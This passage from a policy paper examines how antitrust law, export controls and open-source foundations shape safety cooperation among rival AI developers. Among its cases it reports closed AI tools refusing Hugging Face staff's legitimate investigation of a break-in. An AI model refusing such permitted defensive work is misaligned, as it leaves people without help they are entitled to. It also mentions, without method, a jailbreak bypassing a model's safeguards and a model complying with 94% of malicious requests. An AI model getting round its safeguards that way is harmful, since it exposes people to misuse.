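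China's Anti-Monopoly Law has a comparable exemption, but without a fixed market-share limit for joint research. Article 20 allows agreements that improve technology or develop new products if the firms prove that the agreement does not severely restrict competition and that consumers share the benefits. The law also prohibits agreements to restrict the development of new technology. An alliance that shares research would therefore have a clearer basis for exemption than one that slows research, although Article 20 also covers some agreements that serve the public interest.

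### Sharing safety research and agreeing to slow down

American and European law draw a similar distinction between sharing safety methods and sharing commercial plans. Sharing a safety method leaves each developer free to decide what to build and when to release it, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason and might well find that the sharing benefits competition. The danger is that the discussion moves on to launch dates or product plans. Felstead (2025), analyzing American law on cooperation among AI developers, lists information sharing as a possible concern, along with output limits and agreements to divide a market.

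An agreement to slow down limits what customers can buy, and it may be unlawful even if the intentions behind it are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defense because, under the rule of reason, courts judge how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is a good thing.

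The European Commission has ruled both for and against agreements among competitors that affect pollution. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the agreement. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement by nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, finding that buyers would save money on electricity and society would benefit from lower pollution. AI developers who agreed to withhold a dangerous capability would want to show a similar benefit, but the benefit of preventing a disaster is harder to measure than savings on electricity.

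Legal uncertainty affects even fairly narrow cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes Meserole's testimony that members of the Frontier Model Forum had discussed how to identify adversarial distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, not how to counter it. Several developers could respond by jointly limiting early access to their new models, since a copier needs access to only one comparable model. But this could look like an agreement to restrict output, which courts may treat as illegal per se.

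### The lawsuit of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow AI development together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, publicly supported the proposals that day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that a coordinated slowdown makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

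*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* in more detail. The plaintiffs seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. They argue that the companies made the agreement in public, and they neither cite internal documents nor allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a day later its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say these statements show that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

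Much will depend on whether these statements amount to an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not merely that rivals behaved alike. Several executives can independently believe that AI should advance more slowly. The weeks of joint work help the plaintiffs more, unless the companies discussed only safety methods. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult if the companies have not yet slowed down.

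As of October 3, the case was still at an early stage, and the court had not certified a class, which it must do before the four plaintiffs can represent other subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

### The proposed exemption

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", which implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Ferguson had already expressed a similar view, which he described as personal, in a speech covered by Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He objected to companies seeking an antitrust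 exemption while also asking for new regulations, which could keep competitors out. Another senior American official was less critical and wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

Members of both parties had introduced a bill in Congress in July, before Amodei's essay. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) treats sharing and slowing separately:

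| | Sharing information or help | Delaying or limiting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only to address listed risks, such as weapons, theft by hostile states or loss of control over AI | Only to reduce the same risks |
| Notice | None | To the Justice Department, in advance |
| Safeguard | Members must limit other uses of what they receive | The notice must describe the risk and the planned limits |

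In either case the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop them if their actions were likely to increase the overall risk. The protection for sharing would not cover boycotts, so members could not use it to defend an agreement to shut out a rival, though the bill would not require them to admit anyone.

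*Just Security* makes the strongest case for an exemption. Federal agency guidance would not protect companies from private plaintiffs or state-law claims, and the *Buist* case shows how quickly private plaintiffs can act. Existing procedures are also slow. Advice from the agencies can take months, and notice under the 1984 Act requires a written agreement, which researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw may not have time to negotiate. This requirement is less of a problem for a standing arrangement such as the Forum's, whose members have already signed an agreement. Congress also set a precedent in 2015 when it passed an exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks, after agency guidance issued in 2014 had left companies uncertain. The article's writers helped to develop the new bill, so they are not neutral.

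The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) draws on a November survey that asked former officials and other specialists how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The Chamber reports, without giving vote counts, that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, and that almost none wanted Congress to write a special rule. The best argument for their position is that agencies can revise guidance as AI changes, whereas a statute might soon be out of date and hard to amend. One expert suggested prompt replies to companies that describe a plan and ask whether it is legal, and warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition.

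Some experts wanted neither. They argued that courts can already tell real safety cooperation from a cartel, and that companies could work through a standard-setting body. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise finds that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The most persuasive version of this position is that if AI development needs to slow down, the government should require it. A regulation would bind every developer in the country, including those that would refuse to join an agreement, and companies would not have to negotiate limits among themselves. Even the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation. But regulation would take longer, and the administration opposes such rules.

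These arguments are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the Chamber asked only about slowing down. Its results provide little evidence about an exemption for warning a competitor of an attack. The case for an exemption is strongest for such warnings, which restrict competition much less than slowdowns do and often cannot wait for an agency's reply. For slowdowns, the experts' concern about misuse matters more, and advance notice would only partly address it.

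### How these rules affect the size of an alliance

Together, the rules let small alliances choose their members and push large ones towards admitting firms on neutral terms. This can considerably affect alliance size. The table uses the six-firm market again, with each partner lowering unit cost by $2 and outsiders learning nothing.

| Rule that the firms follow | Largest alliance | Price |
|---|---|---|
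| European 25% limit | None, since two firms have 33% of the market | $42.86 |
| Three independent outsiders, as in the withdrawn American guidelines | 3 | $41.14 |
| Members admit whom they like | 5 | $37.14 |
| Members ignore how an applicant would compete with them | 6 | $34.29 |

In this example, customers do best when the firms ignore the safe harbors and admit everyone, because the example leaves out the competition in research that the safe harbors protect. In the earlier example, where eight firms chose their own research budgets, a single venture reduced costs less than two competing ventures did. An alliance of five of the six firms is in the most difficult position. Refusing the sixth firm risks a claim like the one against the Associated Press, but admitting it may leave no independent research. Letting members continue their own research would reduce the second risk.

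A duty to admit applicants matters much less when outsiders benefit anyway, because firms then choose to stay out, as they did from the alliance of three in the first six-firm example. Yi and Shin compared membership rules and found that neutral admission can even reduce research if firms can form several alliances.

Neutral admission is more promising when an alliance shares safety information only with its members. A duty to admit applicants does not require members to share the information with firms that stay out, so firms still have a reason to join. If the information is valuable enough, every firm may join.

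Competition law and economic incentives conflict most in pacing agreements. Members want every close competitor to join, since a single outsider can overtake them, but the more of the industry an agreement covers, the more it resembles a cartel. The proposed bill would remove much of this conflict by protecting notified agreements of any size. Without the bill, a pacing agreement large enough to work would be an obvious target for a lawsuit.

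## National-security limits on foreign members

A government can exclude some firms on national-security grounds before anyone proposes an alliance, whereas in the models of earlier sections any firm in the industry could be a member. National-security law may forbid a large alliance to admit a rival that competition law requires it to admit on neutral terms.

The effect of a ban on foreign members depends on how large the alliance would otherwise have been. In the six-firm example with a shared benefit, at most three firms stay together. If a government bars two of the six, three of the remaining four can still form an alliance of that size, and the industry does as much research as before. But if members also share private safety information worth $1.5 million to each partner, all six would join without the ban, so the ban reduces the alliance to four members and total research from 36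 units to 18.

In Bloch's six-firm market, five firms form an alliance and refuse the sixth even without a security rule, so a rule that bars one firm does not reduce the others' profits. If the rule bars two firms, the other four form an alliance, and each earns less than it would in an alliance of five. The two barred firms form their own alliance.

### Rules about ownership

Sematech, the American chipmakers' joint venture, at first admitted only American-owned firms, excluding even foreign companies that made chips in the United States. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips during the 1980s, and the Defense Department feared that the military would come to depend on foreign suppliers. The department paid roughly $100 million a year, about half of Sematech's budget. The rule also suited the members, who wanted to win back sales from Japanese competitors.

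Federal funding ended in 1996, and the rule loosened at about the same time. That year Sematech began a project with European, Korean and Taiwanese companies on equipment for larger silicon wafers. Changing the wafer size was very expensive, and equipment makers wanted to build to a single design. Foreign firms later joined through an affiliate, International Sematech. Japanese chipmakers mostly worked through their own consortium, Selete, which resembled the second alliance in Bloch's model.

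The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is milder. It protects foreign firms in joint research from triple damages on the same terms as American firms. If the partners also produce something together, they get that protection only if their main production facilities are in the United States. Each partner, and anyone who controls it, must also be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats American firms in such ventures no worse than its own. The partners' notice to the government must state their nationalities. A production venture that doesn't meet these conditions can still be legal, but it risks triple damages.

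A Chinese developer could therefore join a research alliance under this Act. Export controls are a greater obstacle.

### When sharing information is an export

The Commerce Department's export rules cover technical information as well as goods. A company exports information when it sends it abroad. Revealing certain information to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a *deemed export*. Showing unpublished source code to a Chinese engineer in a California office is an export to China, unless the engineer has permanent residence or asylum.

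Many exports need no license. A company checks in this order:

1. Do the rules cover the information at all? They do not cover published information.
2. Does it appear on the list of controlled technologies? Most ordinary commercial technology does not.
3. Who will receive it, where, and for what use? Technology that is not on the list can usually go to a Chinese company without a license, but not for certain military uses or to a company that the government has singled out.
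4. If the export needs a license, does an exception apply? If not, the company must apply for one.

The U.S. government can restrict exports to specific companies by putting them on its Entity List. In November 2026 it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including the data-center firm Megaspeed, because it saw a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. Anyone who wants to send these companies an item covered by the export rules now needs a license, and Commerce will presume that it should deny the application (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). The government did not have to show that any diversion had happened. A listing does not stop Americans from reading what a company publishes or receiving information from it.

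Export rules exempt published information, which anyone may obtain and share, such as material from a public website or an open conference. Requiring a license for it would achieve little, since foreign governments can already obtain it, and would interfere with science and free speech. A report that circulates only among an alliance's members is not published. The rules therefore mainly restrict the private information that gives firms a reason to join, rather than the published research they can use without joining.

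### Standards bodies after 2019

The US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Within two weeks the IEEE, an engineering society that also sets technical standards, barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban a few days later, after Commerce clarified the rules. The Wi-Fi Alliance and the SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, also restricted Huawei briefly and then restored it.

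Uncertainty about the rule did more lasting damage in standards meetings, where engineers from American companies did not know whether they could discuss technical details with Huawei's engineers present. Some held back while Huawei continued to take part. The rule was meant to weaken Huawei, but this risked giving the company more influence over the next generation of standards.

In June 2020 the Commerce Department created an exception that let companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a license to develop a standard. In September 2022 Commerce extended the exception to every company on the Entity List and to some software, if the participants intend to publish the standard. The exception does not cover joint research for other purposes.

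The RISC-V Foundation, whose members develop a free, open specification for computer processors, avoided the problem differently. It announced in November 2019 that it would move from Delaware to Switzerland, and completed the move in March 2020. The United States had not restricted it, but some members feared that it might. Moving did not free American members from American law, which applies to them and their technology wherever an alliance has its office. RISC-V's best protection was that it published its specifications. (Huawei belongs to an open-source AI foundation that also relies on publication, as the next section explains.)

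### The restriction on two Anthropic models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was offered to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

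Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, which does not rule out a more serious bypass. But the result suggests that the technique gave Chinese users little they did not already have.

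On June 26 the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the order on Mythos. The partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models, and access returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

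The order had an unusual legal basis. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review describes as a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Commerce departed from earlier practice by treating the model itself as controlled technology, when an earlier rule had covered only model weights, and by treating remote use of the model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June.

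The Commerce Department's withdrawal did not settle these questions. Alliance members that test each other's models could suddenly lose access to them, and the order would also affect foreign researchers at the alliance's American members.

The episode did encourage American companies to cooperate. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common way to rate jailbreaks. Its proposal had the same four scores as the method the Frontier Model Forum later published for comment.

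### Accusations of copying

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of copying American models. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry had rejected a similar accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 that summer, while arguing that the technique was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

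The advisory makes it harder to work with these six companies, though it does not make it illegal. It urges American companies to share information with each other, the government and allied countries about copying. It also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. A Chinese laboratory that sent an American model thousands of unusual requests for an honest safety test could look like a copier, and altered answers would spoil its results. The two developers would have to arrange such a test in advance.

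Adding a firm to the Commerce Department's Entity List would have more legal force. Commerce listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November, the administration listed Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex. Alibaba denied that Apex had diverted chips and promised to fight the decision, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Which Chinese firms an American developer can easily work with therefore depends partly on trade relations.

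### China's limits on its own firms

China also restricts its developers. On October 16, 2026, it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports, with public comment open until November 15. A registration requirement took effect immediately. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48) (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) requires companies to register before they sell any of these technologies abroad, license them for use abroad, or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient and describe the technology and its intended use.

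The draft is fairly lenient toward open research, exempting technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson promised nearly automatic licenses for releasing AI technology as open source, for joint research that uses overseas resources and for work on international standards. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas by October 22.

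Cybersecurity is the main exception. The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. Safety researchers use similar tools to measure how dangerous a model is, so a Chinese developer might be free to share a paper on its tests but not the software used to run them.

### Which kinds of cooperation would be lawful

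Suppose an American and a Chinese developer want to work together on safety. Much would depend on the details and on whether the Chinese company is on the Entity List, but the rules point roughly as follows:

| What they share | American rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Outside export controls | Outside the proposed controls |
| Tests of each other's models | Americans can test Chinese models; Chinese access to American models is legally uncertain | Online access to Chinese models is exempt |
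| Private warnings | Often allowed, but technical details may need a license if the recipient is on the list | Limits on telling foreigners about undisclosed software flaws |
| Unpublished weights, code or training methods | An export that may need a license | Registration if the draft covers them, and perhaps a license later |

Published papers are the easiest work to share, even with Z.ai. The developers could also write a paper together, because American rules exempt ongoing research if the partners intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on publication.

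If an American and a Chinese company ran a joint test like the one OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025, it would be lopsided. The American company could download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. To test an American model in return, the Chinese company would need remote access, perhaps with some safeguards relaxed. That access would not be an export under Commerce's older opinions, but it would be under the reasoning of its June letter, so the American company would be wise to ask Commerce first. Alternatively, a third party could test both models, give each developer its own results and publish whatever was safe.

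Private warnings are probably lawful in many cases. Telling a developer that criminals are using its model to attack hospitals reveals no technology, but explaining the attack in detail might. American controls on hacking tools make an exception for reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, but the exception does not remove the separate license requirement for companies on the Entity List. The same detailed warning could therefore be lawful if sent to DeepSeek, provided it is still not on the list, but unlawful if sent to Z.ai without a license.

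A 2021 Chinese regulation also restricts warnings from China. It forbids sharing information about undisclosed flaws in software or network equipment with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. A Chinese developer could tell OpenAI about a flaw in OpenAI's software but could not report it to a foreign alliance. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw.

Access to a model's inner workings is the hardest case. Not all unpublished weights and code need an American license, but Commerce showed in June that it can impose a license requirement within a day. Access is unequal here too, because anyone can study the weights of an open-weight Chinese model, while the leading American models are closed.

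### Security against inclusion

The best argument for the limits is that admitting a foreign partner can create an externality. A company considers its own profit when it decides whether to admit the partner, but the partner's government may gain a military advantage that harms other people. Companies might therefore share too much. Safety information can also be misused. A report on a jailbreak can be used to attack a model until someone fixes the flaw, and a Chinese company may be unable to keep such a report from its government. China's 2021 regulation requires companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days.

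Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that China's military already uses DeepSeek models, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Models of agreements over time only partly support the claim about talks. In Gan's model, a larger lead makes an agreement easier to enforce. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, it takes a much greater fear of catastrophe to make the weaker state pause than to make the leader pause. A large lead may therefore make an agreement safer for the United States to sign but less attractive to China.

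The same paper also contains some of the strongest evidence for including Chinese developers. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These developers could reduce risk most by adopting better safeguards. Their failures can affect everyone because they are only months behind and often release their models' weights.

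Even supporters of tight controls accept part of this argument. In a July 2026 Anthropic post about open-weight models, Amodei calls for keeping advanced chips from China, but also writes that safety testing would have to be global to work, which means that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that the mandatory testing Amodei wants would favor Anthropic over smaller competitors. They see his plans for a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls as an attempt to move closer to the Trump administration, one that conflicts with Anthropic's need to serve customers worldwide. Even if they are right about these motives, the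 security argument remains unanswered.

The two sides often have different information in mind. The case for limits is strong for weights, code and training methods, which could directly help a rival's military. It is weaker for a warning that a terrorist group has found a way to misuse a Chinese model, because withholding the warning leaves the danger in place. The exception for standards shows that Commerce can separate useful cooperation from the rest, but that exception requires eventual publication, and some warnings should never become public. A similar exception for confidential safety reports would have to limit who receives them and what technical detail they contain.

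Governments can also pass on warnings. AsiaOne reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents in September 2026. An American developer that could not lawfully send a report to Z.ai might ask its government to send it through that channel. This would be slower than a direct message, and both governments would read the report before Z.ai, the company that had to act on it.

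## Open-source foundations as lasting alliances among rivals

Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019, yet since February 2026 it has belonged to the same software foundation as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The members share *open-source* software, which anyone may read, change and pass on. Because the software is published, it falls outside export controls, and other companies can use it without joining or paying. In the six-firm example with a shared benefit, free use by outsiders limited the alliance to three members. But rival companies have jointly maintained some open-source programs for decades.

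### Why a company gives its work away

Suppose a company changes a shared program to suit its own product. If it keeps the change private, it must refit the change to every new version of the program. At $10,000 per refit and five versions a year, this costs $150,000 over three years. If it contributes the change to the project instead, it might spend $60,000 once to bring the code up to the project's standard, but other contributors then have to keep the change working when they alter the program.

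When the company contributes a change, its rivals get it too, but the company still gains if this costs it less than $30,000 a year in lost sales. It will tend to contribute changes that customers barely notice and keep private the ones that win customers. It needs no promise from anyone else, because contributing saves it money even if its rivals contribute nothing. In the six-firm example, by contrast, each member did more research than was profitable for it alone.

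Companies also learn from contributing. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Németh and Wachs, 2025) cites work by Frank Nagle in which contributing firms gained more productivity from open-source software than firms that only used it. Other companies sell products that customers use alongside the free program, and these products become more useful as the program improves. IBM, for instance, has long sold hardware, software and services that complement open-source projects, according to *Lessons Learned from Applying Social Network Analysis* (2015).

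### What makes it safe to join

A company that builds its business on a shared program needs to know that it can keep using the program. Many open-source licences are irrevocable, so an owner cannot later withdraw permission to use code it has released under them. The licence for Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide its source code. A rival that sells devices running an improved version of Linux therefore cannot keep the improvements secret, although a company that only runs its improved version on its own servers can.

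An irrevocable licence covers only the code its owner has already released. In March 2024, Redis put new versions of its widely used database under stricter terms to stop cloud providers from selling it as a service without paying. Eight days later the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, announced Valkey, a copy of the last open-source version, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis added an open-source licence again in May 2025, but Valkey continued separately.

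*Forking* means copying a project and developing it independently. The right to fork protects contributors from a leader that abuses its position. Unlike the six-firm alliance's threat to dissolve, the threat to fork is believable, because the new project starts with all the old code. But forking also divides the engineers between two projects, so companies have a reason to settle smaller disputes without it.

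Giving a project to a neutral foundation makes a licence change like Redis's less likely, because no single member then controls the project's name or future terms. Linux is protected in a different way, because its contributors keep the copyright in their own code and nobody could change the licence without the consent of thousands of people.

Since the software is free, membership in a foundation mainly buys influence. Any company can usually join, and the largest payers often get seats on the board. Companies that depend on a project can also gain influence by employing some of the experienced engineers who decide which changes it accepts.

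### How long companies stay

Studies of two large projects show how different the results can be. *Who Will Stop Contributing to OSS Projects?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks companies that contributed to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Commercial Participation in OpenStack* (Zhang, He and Zhou, 2022) and *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examine OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud data centers.

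| | Linux kernel | OpenStack |
|---|---|---|
| Companies studied | 1,322, from 2005 to 2023 | 490, from 2010 to 2018 |
| Share of code changes made by companies | About 70% in 2023 | About 90% |
| Companies that stopped contributing | About 12% a year | About 12% from each version to the next |

If 12% of companies leave each year, half of a group would be gone after five and a half years, and 28% would remain after ten. Linux has therefore lasted because new companies keep replacing those that leave. One in six of the departing companies had been among the top fifth of contributors. Companies that left had typically contributed fewer changes at the start and worked less with other companies than those that stayed.

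OpenStack released about two versions a year and lost roughly 23% of its companies annually, nearly twice the rate for Linux. The comparison is approximate because the Linux study left out companies that took part for less than three months. In OpenStack's later versions, more companies left than joined, and the number contributing to a version fell from 222 to 86 over ten versions, or about five years.

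Rivals cooperated closely on OpenStack. Hewlett-Packard and IBM, for example, both sold cloud services based on it and improved the same component. But many of its backers wanted an alternative to Amazon's cloud, and Amazon kept growing. By December 2016, Cisco and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were pulling back (Fortune, 2016). When Zhang, Liu and colleagues asked developers why their companies had left, the most common explanation was that the company had either achieved its commercial goal or failed to. Linux is probably less vulnerable to such departures because companies use it in phones, cars, servers and many other products, so failure in one market still leaves many contributors with a reason to stay.

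OpenStack also relied heavily on single companies. In each version, one company made most of the changes in about 70% of the projects. When Rackspace withdrew from quark, a networking project it had started, the project became inactive. Projects with a dominant company tended to attract fewer other companies and volunteers. Of 34 developers who answered a survey, 18 thought that dominance reduced other companies' involvement. But a company may also become dominant because nobody else is interested in the project.

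A leading company's departure can do more damage than one would expect from its share of the work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, developed the programming language Rust and laid off many of the people working on it in August 2020. Németh and Wachs studied nearly 30,000 developers and 40,000 Rust projects and found that weekly code changes fell by 9% immediately after the layoffs, and that growth then slowed. Developers using Mozilla email addresses had made only 1.1% of the changes in the first half of that year. Mozilla's true share was probably higher, because some of its developers may have used personal addresses, but they also worked on the most widely used projects.

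Former Mozilla staff and their close collaborators soon resumed contributing. Developers with weaker ties to Mozilla were still contributing less six months later, and fewer newcomers arrived. Németh and Wachs conclude that Mozilla's support had reassured people that Rust would last. In February 2021 Amazon, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla founded the Rust Foundation, so the language no longer depended on one sponsor.

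### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation created the Agentic AI Foundation on December 9, 2025, for software used by AI *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks with other programs. Three companies donated its first projects. Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. The payments company Block donated goose, a program for building and running agents, and OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents.

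A shared standard prevents much duplicated work. If five models each need a separate connector for each of 100 tools, developers must write 500 connectors. With a common protocol, each model and each tool needs only one, for a total of 105. A tool maker has little reason to support a protocol that works with only one model, so Anthropic gained from persuading its rivals to adopt MCP. By the time of the donation, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it.

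The companies at the top have much more control than the others. In its founding announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named eight "Platinum" members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fees and rights listed by the Agentic AI Foundation are:

| Level | Fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Say in the foundation's decisions |
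|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat each, but all eight places are taken |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared board seat, which Gold members fill by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | A place in working groups |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities and governments) | Free | No vote |

The eight Platinum members also fill the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. According to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), anyone may observe the committee's meetings, and members at every level may join the working groups. An AI developer that joins now can therefore help write standards, but it cannot buy the same power as OpenAI or Google. If it dislikes the result, it can still use the software or fork it.

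The foundation grew from 49 members at its launch to 146 in February 2026 and 305 by October 22, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). Huawei and Lenovo, the first two major Chinese companies to join, became Gold members in February. A Huawei executive said in the announcement that agents are central to many of the company's products, from cloud services to consumer devices (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Huawei can therefore profit from common connectors even if American companies also benefit. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reports that Alibaba joined in August. Its affiliate Ant Group joined in October.

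The accusations of copying in September did not stop this cooperation. On October 22, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face each donated a project, which brought the total to ten. According to *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026), Alibaba's and Hugging Face's projects help developers run agents in *sandboxes*, which are isolated test environments. Anthropic's is a format for packaging instructions and examples that teach an agent a task.

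OpenAI donated Open Responses, a common format for the requests that software sends to AI models. It is based on OpenAI's own format, so programs written for OpenAI's models need little change to fit the standard. The standard also makes it easier for OpenAI's customers to switch to a competitor. In the earlier formula for product-market rivalry, easier switching means a higher *g*, which makes firms more reluctant to share private research. Cooperation on connectors could therefore make other kinds of cooperation harder.

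Neutral ownership seems to have helped rivals work together. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released MCP Apps, an extension that drew on OpenAI's earlier work and lets tools display charts and forms inside a conversation. Nalley says the move to the foundation made this possible. But he chairs the foundation's board, and the companies might have cooperated anyway, since OpenAI had adopted MCP before the foundation existed.

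### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA and more than 35 partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for cybersecurity and for making AI agents safer. It now has over 100 partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join at the launch, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* does not list them as partners.

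The alliance promotes open-weight models as well as open tools, and its members have different commercial reasons to support it. NVIDIA gains when more companies can run such models because it sells them the chips. Cloud providers and security companies can sell services around the models. For OpenAI and Anthropic, however, a good open-weight model is a competing product. This may explain why they have not joined the alliance, even though they share connectors with many of the same companies through the Agentic AI Foundation. SpaceXAI has released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, and plans to release the weights of its Grok models.

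NVIDIA's main example of the need for open models is a break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate it with closed AI tools, but the tools blocked their requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to analyze more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Z.ai is not one of the alliance's partners, but Hugging Face could still use its model because anyone can run it.

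The Open Secure AI Alliance also wants to handle information that it cannot immediately publish. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* proposes an exchange called SAFE, which would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, warn those affected, and turn repeated failures into protections that anyone could use. As of December the proposal was still open for comment. If the alliance adopts it, SAFE will depend on trust among members, as the Frontier Model Forum's private channel does, and an open-source licence will not help build that trust.

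### How far the model extends to AI safety

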